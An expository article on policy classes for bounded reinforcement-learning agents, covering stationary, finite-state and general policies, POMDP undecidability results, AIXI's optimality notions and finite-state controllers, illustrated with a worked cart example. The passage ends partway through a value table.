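# Policy classes for bounded agents and the optimality results that hold for each

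## Policies, environments and the meanings of "bounded"

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can tell apart. A policy class is the set of policies that a theorem assumes the agent can follow. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards), control theory and operations research mostly work with three classes. General policies can use everything the agent has seen and done, finite-state controllers use a fixed, finite amount of memory, and stationary policies use only the current state or observation. Every real agent has finite memory and finite time to compute, yet many of the best-known theorems are about agents with neither limit. Whether a theorem applies to a given machine therefore often depends on the policy class it assumes.

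### The interaction loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes its internal state and produces a numerical reward and the next observation. The history at step $t$ is the list of the agent's observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the history's unbounded growth.

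*Learning from Scarce Experience* describes a cart that shuttles loads between the two ends of a line. Suppose the line has only three positions. The cart picks up a load whenever it is at the left end, drops it on reaching the right end, and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. At each step it moves one position left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It starts at the left end with a load.

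If the cart had a sensor for its load, its problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. The cart's MDP has four states: left end (always loaded), middle and loaded, middle and empty, and right end (always empty). Each state has one obviously right move.

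In the original problem the cart sees its position but not its load, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) defines a POMDP as the four ingredients of an MDP plus three more: a set of observations, the probability of each observation, and starting probabilities over the states. The environment still obeys the Markov property, but the cart's observations do not, because "middle" now covers two states that call for opposite moves. The history distinguishes these states, since the cart is loaded exactly when the last end it visited was the left one.

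Some recent work defines environments without hidden states. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment as a function from the history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation, on the grounds that neither the agent nor, often, its designer has access to the environment's state. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition. The definition loses no generality, because it covers the same problems as a POMDP with infinitely many states.

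### Discounted value

To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one is the discounted value, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write as

$$J^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. (Average reward per step is a common alternative, and Abel and colleagues leave the choice open.)

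A cart that keeps driving to the right end and back to the left end delivers at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is $0.9 + 0.9^5 + 0.9^9 + \dots = 0.9/(1 - 0.9^4)$, or about 2.62. No policy can do better, because a round trip takes four steps.

A cart with no memory can have one fixed move for each position. If its move in the middle is "left", it never delivers anything. If the move is "right", it delivers its first load at step 2 and then moves back and forth, empty, between the middle and the right end forever, which gives a value of 0.90. Choosing the middle move at random does better because the cart eventually returns to the left end. The best random policy moves right from the middle about 62% of the time and has a value of about 1.46.

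### Three nested classes

A stationary policy is a finite-state controller whose memory holds only the latest observation. A finite-state controller is a general policy, because the history determines which node (memory state) it is in, or the probability of each node if it flips coins. Both inclusions are strict. The cart's round trip takes one bit of memory, which no stationary policy has. The second inclusion is strict because no finite-state controller can press a button at steps 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with each gap one step longer than the last, if its observation never changes. A controller with $m$ nodes must revisit a node within $m$ steps and from then on repeats itself, and coin flips do not help. A clock-aware controller, whose rules may also depend on the number of the current step, can do it with a single node. Such controllers sit between finite-state controllers and general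 policies. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that a controller with infinitely many nodes can represent any policy.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) similarly classifies programs that operate a computer by whether their policies are memoryless, have a compact internal memory, or use a growing record of past observations and actions. Agents built on large language models commonly belong to the last group. But their context window is finite, so the record only approximates the history, and strictly speaking these agents also have finite memory.

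### Optimal in which class?

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the class of policies it is compared with. Sinha and Mahajan define the best value for each class $\Pi$ as the supremum of $J^\pi$ over all $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and call a policy optimal in $\Pi$ if it attains that value. Abel and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of a reinforcement learning problem, which consists of an environment, a measure of performance and a set of agents to maximise over.

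Regret also needs a class. It is the shortfall of an agent's performance from the best in some comparator class, the set of policies against which one measures the agent. For the memoryless cart that always turns right in the middle, the regret runs from nothing to almost twice what the cart earns:

| Comparator class | Best policy for the cart | Best value | Regret of "always right in the middle" |
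|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, no coin flips | Always right in the middle | 0.90 | 0 |
| All stationary policies | Right in the middle about 62% of the time | 1.46 | 0.56 |
| Finite-state controllers with one bit of memory | Round trips | 2.62 | 1.72 |
| General policies | Round trips | 2.62 | 1.72 |

Enlarging a policy class can never lower its best value, because the larger class still contains every policy in the smaller one. How much the best value rises depends on the environment. For the cart, the first bit of memory raises it a great deal, and adding more memory has no further effect.

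A regret bound limits how much worse a policy performs than the best policy in a particular comparison class. Nixon, for instance, bounds the regret of a controller chosen on a simplified model of the environment, relative to the best controller in the same fixed family. Zero regret would mean that the simplification caused no loss in performance within the family, but it would not show how far the family falls short of general policies.

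### Five things "bounded" can mean

Abel and colleagues call an agent bounded if it has finitely many internal states and computes the next one from the current state, its last action and the new observation. This limits memory only loosely, since the number of states can be any finite number. Under this definition, the learning programs DQN and MuZero are bounded agents, as are the other agents that people have built, provided they have no source of random bits. Nixon sets a tighter bound of at most $m$ nodes in a task that lasts $T$ steps. Martin and colleagues also limit the agent's input, which passes through a fixed filter, as when a robot's camera produces larger images than its processor can take.

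Limiting an agent's memory is different from limiting its computing time. A finite-state controller with an enormous table of rules has bounded memory, but its definition doesn't count the time it takes to look up a rule, or the time someone spent filling in the table. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian focus on computing time. They describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, and they propose judging an agent against the best program its own machine can run. Game theorists had shown that players with few enough memory states can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length, where unlimited players always defect. Russell and Subramanian point out that this result limits the players' memory rather than their speed.

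*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) presents the most recent version of the idea, in which an agent has a budget of work that covers reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating beliefs. Sunehag contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans over every computable environment and takes no account of its own computation. *Boundedly rational agents*, on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term in a similar but more informal way, for agents that cannot evaluate every possible action and so cannot literally maximise expected utility outside very simple cases.

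A third kind of limit applies to the length of the agent's program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers all programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ units of time per step, and constructs an agent, AIXI*tl*, that does at least as well as any of them by a particular standard. The standard requires each program to come with a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. AIXI*tl* runs all the programs and picks the most promising, which takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ units of time per step. Both AIXI*tl* and the programs it is compared with are therefore time-bounded, but AIXI*tl*'s bound is far too large for it to belong to their class.

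An agent may also have a limited planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Section 1.5, *Agent Design Space*, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* treats the planning horizon as a design dimension separate from computational limits. The two limits often occur together in practice. The planners in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) search until they have explored a budgeted number of states, carry out the partial plan, and then search again.

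Even with perfect memory, an agent can fail because its planning horizon is too short. Suppose the cart is at the right end and has the load sensor and a perfect record of its past, but looks only three steps ahead. The next delivery is four steps away, so every move looks equally worthless. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof. For an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead, it constructs an environment in which a good action and a decoy differ only at step $k+1$. The agent therefore values them equally, while a step-by-step score favours the decoy.

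Finally, "bounded" can describe how well an agent performs, with no limit on its resources. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) calls a goal-conditioned policy (one that takes a goal as input) bounded if its chance of reaching any goal up to a set complexity is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy has. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses the less ambiguous term "δ-optimal" for its competent agents.

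Two of the papers use "bounded" in different senses. Abel and colleagues write that "bounded agents cannot retain histories of arbitrary sizes", while Richens and colleagues define a bounded agent as one with "a failure rate that is bounded relative to the optimal agent". David Abel is an author of both papers, so the difference hardly reflects rival schools. Neither property implies the other. A cart that always drives left has one internal state and never delivers anything, so it is bounded in the first sense but not in the second for any $\delta$ below 1. An agent that needs unlimited memory but always succeeds is bounded only in the second sense. A theorem about agents bounded in one sense therefore can't be applied to agents bounded in the other without further argument.

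### Kinds of result

Theorems that depend on the policy class fall into roughly five groups.

- Existence: does any policy in the class attain the class's best value? Sinha and Mahajan remark that bounded rewards guarantee a well-defined value for each policy, but that the existence of an optimal one is not immediately obvious.
- Sufficiency: when does a smaller class contain a policy as good as the best in a larger one? For the cart, one bit of memory is enough.
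- Difficulty: how hard is it to find the best policy in the class? Smaller classes are not always easier to search. An agent that forgets resembles a team whose members cannot pool what they know, and Sinha and Mahajan show that the standard methods for MDPs then no longer apply directly.
- What competence implies: if an agent performs well, what must it know or remember? Richens and colleagues, for example, recover a model of the environment from the agent's policy alone.
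- Comparisons of reward functions: when do two rewards favour the same behaviour? Suppose the cart earned a reward for its first delivery only. Among stationary policies without coin flips nothing would change, because no such cart ever delivers twice. Give the cart one bit of memory and the two rewards come apart: round trips are worth 2.62 under the original reward and 0.90 under the new one.

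## General policies: what holds when an agent can use its whole history

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of finite histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over the actions. A general policy is then any function

$$\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ is the probability of action $a$ after history $h_t$. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use this definition and count past rewards as part of the history. The definition doesn't require that any program can compute the function. There are only countably many programs and uncountably many general policies, so no computer can run most of them. The best value in this class is still worth knowing, because it is a ceiling for every agent in the same environment.

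### Why coin flips add nothing

Game theorists distinguish three kinds of strategy. A pure strategy assigns one action to each history. With a mixed strategy, the agent picks a pure strategy at random before the start and follows it throughout. With a behavioural strategy, the agent randomises independently at each step, with probabilities that may depend on the history, so general policies as defined above are behavioural strategies.

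Sinha and Mahajan explain in two steps why the best pure strategy is as good as any strategy in the whole class. First, the value of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the values of its pure strategies, so at least one of them does as well as the average. Second, Kuhn's theorem (1953) applies to players with perfect recall, who never forget anything they have seen or done. For such players, every behavioural strategy has a mixed strategy that produces the same behaviour with the same probabilities, and vice versa.

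To see why, suppose the agent flips all its coins in advance, one for each possible history, and writes the results in a table, which is a pure strategy. Because the history grows at every step, the agent uses each entry at most once, and an early flip has the same odds as a late one. An agent that forgets can return to the same entry and reuse an old flip, which is why the memoryless cart earns 1.46 with coin flips and 0.90 without.

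The result assumes a single agent that maximises expected reward without side constraints. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 10 and uses 2 units of fuel, another earns 0 and uses no fuel, and the agent may use at most 1 unit on average. Choosing between them with a fair coin meets the limit and earns 5 on average, while the only plan that meets it without randomising earns 0. Randomising also helps against an opponent who can anticipate the agent's moves, as in rock-paper-scissors.

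### Summaries that lose nothing

Since the history never stops growing, an agent in practice keeps an agent state $z_t$, which it computes from the previous agent state, its last action and the new observation. Sinha and Mahajan call the agent state an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = r(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

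The first condition is that the summary predicts the next reward as well as the full history does. The second is that it predicts its own next value as well as the full history does, which holds whenever it predicts the next observation that well. The cart's position fails the first condition, because moving right from the middle gives a reward of 1 after some histories and 0 after others. Position plus one bit for the load meets both conditions. The full history trivially meets both too.

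With an information state, the agent can find an optimal policy by dynamic programming, which means solving for the value of every summary at once:

$$V(z) = \max_a \Big[ r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z, a)\, V(z') \Big].$$

The theorem is that an agent that always takes a maximising action achieves the highest value any general policy can achieve. For any given action, two histories with the same summary give the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next summary. This also holds at every later step, so the agent gains nothing by treating the two histories differently.

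For the cart with $\gamma = 0.9$, we can solve four equations instead of evaluating infinitely many histories. The values are 2.62 at the left end, 2.91 in the middle with a load, 2.12 at the right end and 2.36 in the middle without a load. From the loaded middle, moving right is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2.12 = 2.91$, while moving left is worth $0.9 \times 2.62 = 2.36$.

### A belief update with numbers

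The belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state, is an information state in every POMDP. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, write its update as follows. If $b$ is the current belief and the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new probability of state $q$ is

$$b_{a,o}(q) = \frac{\sum_{q'} b(q')\, T(o, q \mid q', a)}{\sum_{q''} \sum_{q'} b(q')\, T(o, q'' \mid q', a)},$$

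where $T(o, q \mid q', a)$ is the probability of moving from $q'$ to $q$ and observing $o$. This is Bayes' rule, with a step for the movement of the environment.

Suppose the cart's loader is unreliable, so the cart leaves the left end loaded with probability 0.8. During each move, a load falls off with probability 0.1. The cart now has a scale that is right only 75% of the time. The cart moves to the middle and the scale reads "light".

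| Hidden state in the middle | Probability before the reading | Chance of reading "light" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.39 = 0.46 |
| Empty | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.39 = 0.54 |

If the scale had read "heavy", the probability of a load would have risen to 0.89.

In the original problem the cart knows where it starts and nothing happens at random, so its belief that it has a load is always 0 or 1, which is the same one bit of memory as before. The faulty cart's belief can take a new value after every new sequence of readings, and dynamic programming then involves infinitely many beliefs. With a fixed number of steps left, the problem still has a finite description. Each plan's value is a straight-line function of the belief, so the best value at any belief is the highest of finitely many straight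 lines. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the number of straight pieces in this best-value function can grow exponentially.

Another drawback of the belief state is that computing it requires the exact probabilities of the environment. Sinha and Mahajan therefore also study summaries that an agent can keep without a model, including some that meet the two conditions only approximately and so lose some value.

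### What no algorithm can decide

The results so far show what an optimal policy looks like; the next concerns how well it performs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with no fixed end and every threshold $c$, whether some policy has a value above $c$. The result covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and avoiding certain states.

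The position on approximation depends on the criterion. The abstract of the conference version, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, extended the results to "corresponding approximation problems" without qualification. The 2003 abstract limits that extension to undiscounted objectives. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, bring the results for expected reward up to date:

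| What the agent maximises | Is the best value above $c$? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable | Yes |
| Discounted reward, no end | Undecidable | Yes, to any precision |
| Undiscounted total reward, no end | Undecidable | No |
| Average reward per step, no end | Undecidable | No |

Latha and colleagues also consider whether the best value is at least $c$. That question is undecidable for the last two criteria, even if the agent's observations carry no information, and still open for discounted reward. For a horizon no longer than the number of states, it is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) reports that the same problem is NP-complete for agents that observe nothing.

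### The reduction from probabilistic automata

Madani and colleagues adapted an older result about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that this is a POMDP in which the agent sees nothing. The letters are the agent's actions, and a policy is a word. An algorithm that could decide whether a blind agent can reach a goal with probability at least $c$ could therefore decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability at least $c$.

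Fijalkow gives a short proof that no algorithm can do the latter. It starts from Post's Correspondence Problem, which is known to be undecidable. An instance of the problem is a set of tiles, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on top and bottom. The proof turns this into a question about automata in three steps.

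1. Build an automaton that converts a string into a probability. At each digit it stops with probability ½, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. Otherwise it reads on, and it rejects if the string runs out. It accepts "11" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, which is 0.11 in binary.
2. Build a second automaton whose letters are the tiles. It flips a coin at the start, then runs the first automaton either on the top string or on the bottom string with acceptance and rejection swapped. Its chance of accepting is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{top} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{bottom})$, which is exactly ½ when the two numbers agree. (The strings must end in 1, since 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number.)
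3. Run two independent copies of the second automaton, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. This happens with probability $p(1-p)$, which reaches ¼ only when $p = ½$.

So some word has an acceptance probability of at least ¼ exactly when the tiles have a matching sequence. For example, suppose tile A has 1 on top and 11 on the bottom, and tile B has 11 on top and 1 on the bottom. Tile A alone gives $p = 3/8$ and an acceptance probability of 15/64. The sequence AB spells 111 on both sides and gives 16/64, which is ¼.

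A near miss can come even closer to ¼ than this, so the argument so far does not rule out approximation. Fijalkow rules it out with a second construction, which gives a streamlined proof of a 1989 result by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton. In each of a series of rounds, a coin flip puts the agent on a winning or a losing branch, where it runs the same test $n$ times. Each test keeps it on the winning branch with probability $x$, or on the losing branch with probability $1-x$, and otherwise starts a new round. The agent wins or loses once it stays on its branch through all $n$ tests. With $x = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, only about one round in 325 reaches a decision, but a win is then 58 times as likely as a loss. When $x$ is above ½, longer rounds push the chance of winning towards 1. When $x$ is ½ or less, the chance never exceeds ½. An algorithm that could tell a best probability of 1 from one of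 at most ½ would thus solve the original undecidable problem.

An agent with no deadline can wait for a decisive round. But at a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after about 3,600 steps is worth almost nothing, so the amplification fails.

### What discounting rescues

Latha and colleagues show that ignoring everything after step $N$ changes the discounted reward by at most $\gamma^N r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. An algorithm can therefore solve the shortened problem and increase $N$ until the error is small enough to tell whether the best value is above or below $c$. It runs forever only when the best value is exactly $c$, so under discounting these exact ties are the only source of undecidability.

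That helps little in practice. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, getting the error below 0.01 requires planning 66 steps ahead. If there are two possible observations at each step, a complete plan for those steps has an entry for each of about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ observation sequences. Fijalkow and colleagues describe scale as the remaining difficulty in the discounted case. The better algorithms avoid listing every plan. Heuristic search value iteration, for example, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best value and narrows the gap between them.

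Some undiscounted problems are also tractable. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal if the current state, action and observation always determine the next state. Once an agent in such an environment knows the state, it never loses track of it. The original cart meets this condition, but the faulty one doesn't, because its scale reading doesn't reveal whether a load has just fallen off. They also cite a 2025 result that the best chance of avoiding bad states can be approximated in every POMDP, although Madani and colleagues had shown that the exact question is undecidable.

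### AIXI and its optimality

All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of its environment. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, begins with only a prior over environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it through the mixture

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all computable environments (strictly, a slightly larger class that programs can approximate from below). A standard choice for the weight is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, so simple environments count for more. AIXI is any general policy that maximises expected discounted reward in $\xi$. By construction, no other policy has a higher weighted average over these environments.

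*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this average as a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI as its upper bound. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, but computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter argue that a program could store AIXI's actions for every history of up to $k$ steps in a table and do anything afterwards, since discounting makes the later steps negligible. The argument proves that such a table exists but doesn't explain how to fill it in.

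### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A high average under an arbitrary prior is only weak support for a policy, so Hutter also looked for a guarantee that could be stated without the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal over a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that the policy optimal in the mixture is Pareto optimal, and presents Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

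Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets the condition over all computable environments. If a rival beats a policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. There is then another environment, which Leike and Hutter call a "buddy environment", that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. $\pi$ beats the rival in this environment, so the rival isn't at least as good everywhere.

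A policy that always moves left is thus Pareto optimal, since some computable environment rewards exactly that. The buddy environment needs only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is equally trivial over the class of all finite-state POMDPs. The buddy environment is also computable even when $\pi$ is not, because its definition uses only one history and one of $\pi$'s actions. The result concerns a large class of environments, but in a single known environment, Pareto optimality is the same as ordinary optimality and excludes many policies.

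That leaves the weighted average, and Leike and Hutter show how much it depends on the prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that gives no reward forever after the agent departs from $\pi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, this environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture, so the agent never sees evidence against it. If the prior gives this environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.0099 from departing from $\pi$. AIXI with this prior will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to yield more than 0.01.

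Such a prior is an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the prior's programming language translate easily into some reference language only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. That seems right for guarantees that have to hold from the first step, when the agent's behavior depends mostly on the prior.

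### Guarantees that survive

Asymptotic optimality allows a policy to perform poorly at first, but requires the difference between the best attainable value and the policy's own value to shrink to zero as the history grows, in every environment of the class. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, because it can stop exploring too soon. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn that an untried action is better.

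Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling passes a version of the test. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior (its prior, updated on the history) and follows the optimal policy for that environment. It keeps to this policy long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, then draws again. At $\gamma = 0.9$, covering 99% takes 44 steps. The expected shortfall goes to zero if the true environment is in the countable class covered by the agent's prior and has positive prior weight. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

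Thompson sampling's randomness matters here because, as Leike and colleagues note, no deterministic policy can achieve this convergence over all computable environments. This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem. In each environment, some deterministic policy does as well as Thompson sampling, but that policy varies with the environment, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

A policy can also become asymptotically optimal by making an irreversible mistake. If one wrong move leaves the agent with no reward forever, every policy is optimal from then on and the shortfall is zero. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability, which roughly means that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. With that assumption and some minor conditions on the discounting, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Without recoverability,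 exploration may do lasting damage, and Leike and Hutter doubt that asymptotic optimality is a good standard at all.

### Agents that belong to their own environment

AIXI can also fail to meet the requirement that the true environment be in the agent's class. Its class contains environments that programs can at least approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. An environment that contains another AIXI can therefore fall outside the class, and so can a full account of AIXI's own behaviour. Two works from 2025 study agents that treat themselves as part of the world.

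*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions. The paper tests it on an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. On some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. An adversary has to choose those actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add to 1 removes the failure for deterministic environments.

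*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of several such agents together. Each agent has a prior over whole "universes", which include its own policy and the other agents. If the true universe is among its hypotheses (the "grain of truth" condition), its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The agents then approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs can link an agent's choice to the choices of similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies, an agent may cooperate because it expects its copy to do the same, even though defection is the rational choice in standard game theory.

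Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition over a class that includes all computable universes. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Unlike AIXI, an agent with such an oracle can belong to its own class of hypotheses. The guarantee is limited, because an agent's best response to its own beliefs can still be a poor choice if those beliefs are wrong about actions it never tries. The agents are also not bounded. Wyeth and Hutter note that a program can approximate a reflective oracle in the limit, but they regard the need for unlimited computation as the main limitation of the version of AIXI that uses one.

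## Finite-state controllers: what an agent with fixed memory can do

A general policy can use the whole history, but a finite-state controller has only a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a rule that picks the action and a rule that picks the next node. Either rule may be randomized.

### Moore and Mealy machines

Controllers come in two forms, named after Edward Moore and George Mealy. In a Moore machine the new observation changes the node, and the node alone then determines the action:

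$$n_t = \eta(n_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \psi(n_t).$$

In a Mealy machine the action also depends directly on the current observation:

$$a_t = \psi(n_t, o_t), \qquad n_{t+1} = \eta(n_t, o_t).$$

The cart can make its round trips with a Moore machine that has two nodes, "drive right" and "drive left". The machine starts in "drive right", switches to "drive left" when it observes the right end, switches back when it observes the left end, and stays in its current node between the ends. The direction of travel carries the same information as the load, so the machine does not represent the load separately.

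A stationary policy is a Mealy machine with one node, because it consults only the current observation. In a Moore machine the action depends only on the node, so the node has to record the latest observation. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives a stationary policy one node per observation, though observations that call for the same action can share a node. The memoryless cart that always turns right in the middle needs one Mealy node or two Moore nodes, while the cart that makes round trips needs two nodes in either form. In general, a Mealy machine with $m$ nodes and $k$ actions can be converted to a Moore machine with at most $mk$ nodes.

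Node counts from different papers are not always comparable, because the papers define controllers differently. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) and Abel and colleagues define them in Moore form. In Ivanov's *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory* (2025), the policy can depend on both the memory and the current observation. *My Brain is Full* (2013) uses "finite-state controller" only for machines that tie each node to an action, and calls policies without that tie "free finite memory" policies.

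With two observations and two actions, a deterministic Mealy machine with $m$ nodes has $2m$ combinations of node and observation, and the designer assigns each one of two actions and one of $m$ next nodes. That gives $(2m)^{2m}$ machines with a given starting node, which is 4 for one node, 256 for two, 46,656 for three and about $10^{26}$ for ten. Of the 256 two-node machines, 112 never reach their second node or take the same actions in both nodes, so the 256 produce only 148 distinct behaviours. A deterministic general policy can choose a separate action after every sequence of observations, which allows $2^{62}$ policies for the first five steps and uncountably many over an infinite horizon.

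### Which behaviours need only finite memory

A deterministic agent's actions follow from its observations, so its behaviour is a function $F$ from sequences of observations to sequences of actions. A version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about automata, shows which of these functions a finite-state controller can produce. There are three conditions, and together they are necessary and sufficient:

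1. $F$ gives exactly one action per observation.
2. $F$ is causal, meaning that later observations never change earlier actions.
3. The histories fall into finitely many classes. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same class if, whatever observations follow, the agent acts in the same way after $x$ as after $x'$.

The first two conditions hold for every deterministic general policy, so only the third restricts which of these policies qualify. One direction of the proof is short. If a Mealy machine with $m$ nodes is in the same node after two histories, it acts identically from then on, so there are at most $m$ classes.

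For the other direction, we build a machine whose nodes are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty history. On observation $o$, it moves from the class of $x$ to the class of $x$ followed by $o$ and outputs the last action in $F(xo)$. Any member of the class gives the same result, because two histories that no future observations can distinguish remain indistinguishable after one more observation. By induction on the length of the history, the machine reproduces $F$. The number of classes is the smallest number of nodes a Mealy machine for $F$ can have.

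An agent that observes 0s and 1s and must press a button exactly when the number of 1s so far is a perfect square fails the third condition. It must distinguish a history with two 1s from one with five, because two more 1s bring the counts to 4 and 7, and it should press the button only at 4. The same is true of any two counts $a < b$. The gaps between successive squares keep growing, so we can add 1s until the smaller count reaches a square $k^2$ whose gap to the next square exceeds $b - a$. The larger count then falls between those two squares. Every count therefore needs its own class, and no finite number of nodes is enough.

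The rule is simple enough for a program with a single counter to follow, and the counter needs only 20 bits to count past 999,999. A controller with a million nodes can follow the rule equally far, but no fixed number of nodes is enough to follow it forever.

The theorem gives the smallest machine for a given behaviour. Finding the smallest machine for a given task is harder, because several behaviours may be optimal. One approach is to group together histories after which every plan leads to the same probabilities of future observations and rewards. Ivanov shows that an agent with one memory state per group can act optimally, but that this grouping doesn't always give the smallest optimal memory.

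In Ivanov's counterexample, an agent sees five random bits and must then report whether fewer than three of them were 1s. A counter with four states (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more) is enough. After four bits, the counter keeps the histories 0000 and 0001 in separate states, even though "fewer than three" will be correct for both whatever the fifth bit is. A machine that merged them would need extra states to track how many bits had passed, because the difference between no 1s and one 1 still matters after three bits. This would add more states than the merger removes.

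### The value of a controller

Neither the node nor the hidden state of the environment is enough to predict the agent's future, but the pair of them is. The node determines the action, the hidden state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and observation, and the observation determines the next node. So the pairs form a Markov chain. For a deterministic Moore machine the value of each pair satisfies

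$$V(n,s) = r(s,\psi(n)) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,o} P(s',o \mid s,\psi(n))\; V(\eta(n,o),\,s').$$

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The two-node cart has eight pairs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their values are:

| Hidden state | Node "drive right" | Node "drive left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| Middle, loaded | 2.91 | 2.36 |
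| Right end | 1.91 | 2.12 |
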